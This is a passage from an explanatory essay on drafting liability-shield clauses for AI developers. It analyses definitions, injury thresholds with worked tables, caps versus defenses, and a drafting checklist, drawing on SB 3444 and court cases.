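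Definitions affect the answer in small ways. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel explains that "means" limits a term to what follows, while "includes" leaves room for more, so the specimen's "means" supports the strict judge's reading. SB 3444 described an AI model as a component of a system. The attorney Elena Gurevich, quoted by PPC Land, thinks this wording departs from other states' frontier laws and might cover parts of a system that are not AI.

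Since nobody can define an unknown product, the drafter has to choose which side loses when one appears. The better default is no protection: "Subsection (a) applies only to a fixed version of a model that the developer described in a report on that version." The household assistant changes nightly, so it would not be protected, and ordinary injury law would apply. A company left out can lobby for an amendment more easily than future victims can, though an amendment can take years. After *McBoyle*, Congress did not add aircraft to the theft law until 1945.

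### What happens at the hundredth injury

None of these redrafts fixes the problem with the threshold. In this example, each seriously injured person would recover $2 million in an ordinary lawsuit, and the developer meets the clause's conditions. The table compares the specimen clause, a $200 million cap, and a defense with the same conditions as the specimen but no threshold.

| People injured | Total loss | Developer owes under the specimen | Under a $200 million cap | Under a defense at every scale |
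|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | Nothing |
| 95 | $190 million | $190 million | $190 million | Nothing |
| 105 | $210 million | Nothing | $200 million | Nothing |
| 1,000 | $2 billion | Nothing | $200 million | Nothing |

Under the specimen clause, a developer owes $198 million for 99 injuries and nothing for 100, so proving one more injury would save it $198 million. Its lawyers would look for people with borderline injuries and argue that those injuries were serious, while the other victims' lawyers would argue that they were minor.

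The clause also penalizes some safety spending. Suppose a $5 million filter would reduce the injuries in an accident from 105 to 95. Under ordinary law, the filter saves the developer a net $15 million. Under the clause, it costs the developer $195 million, because the developer pays for the filter and then loses the shield. Companies do not plan for accidents this precisely, and a jury might find that refusing the filter was reckless. Still, a statute should not make developers pay more when fewer people are injured.

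Other combinations are just as odd. An accident that seriously injures 60 people and destroys $700 million of property meets neither threshold, so the developer owes $820 million. If an accident seriously injures 100 people and destroys no property, it meets the injury threshold and the developer owes nothing. Neither the specimen nor SB 3444 requires all the injuries to come from one event, so a developer whose model hurt 60 people in March and 50 in September could try to add them together to reach the threshold. The words "single incident" in the July FRONTIER text would prevent this.

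Hirsch recommends asking who will apply a provision and exactly what that person will have to do. He learned this after one of his own bills became law and an official phoned to say that the calculation it required was impossible because the data did not exist. A trial judge applying the specimen would have the same trouble. On the day the suit begins, nobody may know whether 98 people were seriously injured or 103, and a patient who dies months later could defeat everyone else's claims. The British drafter of the pineapple clause noticed a milder version of this problem in a turnover test that businesses could not check until the year was over. The drafter suggested using the previous year's figure, but an accident has no earlier figure to use.

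A cap removes the jump and lets victims of smaller accidents keep their full claims. But when 1,000 people are injured, each gets only $200,000 under a $200 million cap, a tenth of the loss. A fixed sum may also matter little to a rich company. The British drafter doubted that a £2,000 maximum penalty would worry a large business, and suggested a percentage of turnover instead. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, $200 million is about a day and a half of sales.

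Applying the defense at every scale of harm also avoids a jump in liability, and the judge doesn't have to count injured people. But a careless developer that had published a report would owe nothing, even if it had injured only one person. A legislature could justify that only with much stricter conditions, such as requiring the developer to fix every serious problem that an independent auditor found.

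If a legislature wants to protect developers from ruinous claims, the cap fits that purpose best, but the clause still has to say how victims share the money. Hirsch shows how much such a detail can matter, using the example of an instruction that no state should receive less than $100,000 from a grant program. New York would get $1,036,300 or $726,600, depending on the order of the arithmetic.

### A checklist for drafters and for people judging a draft

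The order matters, because someone who cannot list any suits at the first step has no reason to go on to the others.

| Step | What the drafter should do | What someone judging the draft should check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Injuries | List the suits the clause should stop, and similar ones it should allow | Try each suit on the text and see whether the answer matches the sponsor's |
| 2. Plaintiffs | State whether customers, strangers, governments and insurers can sue | Look for a plaintiff the text does not mention |
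| 3. Link to the harm | Replace "relating to" with "for" or a causal test | Find the most remote claim that still fits |
| 4. Borrowed words | Look up how courts have read each one, then define it | Search for words such as "publisher", "requirement" and "unavoidable" |
| 5. Conditions | Require more than other laws do, and state what an omission costs | Ask whether a careless company could comply |
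| 6. Numbers | Calculate the bill just below and just above each threshold | Ask who has to count, when, and from which records |
| 7. Stage | Choose immunity from suit or a defense, in those words | Ask whether a judge could rule on the complaint alone |
| 8. Other laws | Name the state claims and statutes that survive | Look for "common law" in the savings clause |
| 9. Change | Choose a default for new products, and end the shield when the matching duties end | Find out who will collect evidence on how the law is working |

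The last check comes from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, whose *Legislation Checklists* (2023) include questions about where the greatest uncertainty lies and how officials will gather information about it. For a liability shield, officials would need to know how many suits it stopped and what happened to the people who brought them. Courts do not routinely collect this information, so the statute would have to require someone to collect it.

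### What better wording cannot prevent

Legislative counsel interpret a statute in the abstract and imagine future cases, while judges start from the facts in front of them, according to the introduction that CALC (2015), an association of legislative drafters, wrote for an article by Daniel Lovric. A judge who has heard from 400 bereaved families may find an ambiguity that nobody noticed while the bill was in committee.

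Judges do not always follow Congress's instructions on how to read statutes. John Yates, a Florida fisherman, threw undersized fish overboard to keep them from federal inspectors, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "tangible object". In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a fish was not a tangible object under that law, relying partly on the section's heading, which mentioned only records. The Loophole (2016), a journal for drafters, describes an article by Toby Dorsey, a congressional drafter, that uses the case as an example of courts ignoring legislative instructions not to use headings.

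A statement of purpose is not a reliable remedy either. It can help explain a provision but generally does not override the provision's plain words, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*. The House drafting guide discourages purpose statements that only summarize the bill, because any difference from the operative text may have effects that are hard to predict.

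Legislators can also undo a careful draft. In April 2026, the sponsor of SB 3444, Senator Cunningham, was already saying that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reported. A clause that changes in negotiation needs testing again, and there may be no time. Sometimes a word is vague because legislators could not agree on a clearer one.

An article in The Loophole (2026) advises drafters to aim for rational rather than flawless legislation. The committee could take a modest step in that direction by publishing its test suits with the answers its members intended. Judges in *Zeran* had no such record on whether a service had to act on a complaint. The list would not bind anyone. Putting it in the statute would be riskier, because judges might treat the examples as limits, as the Sandy Hook dissenters did with the examples in the gun law.
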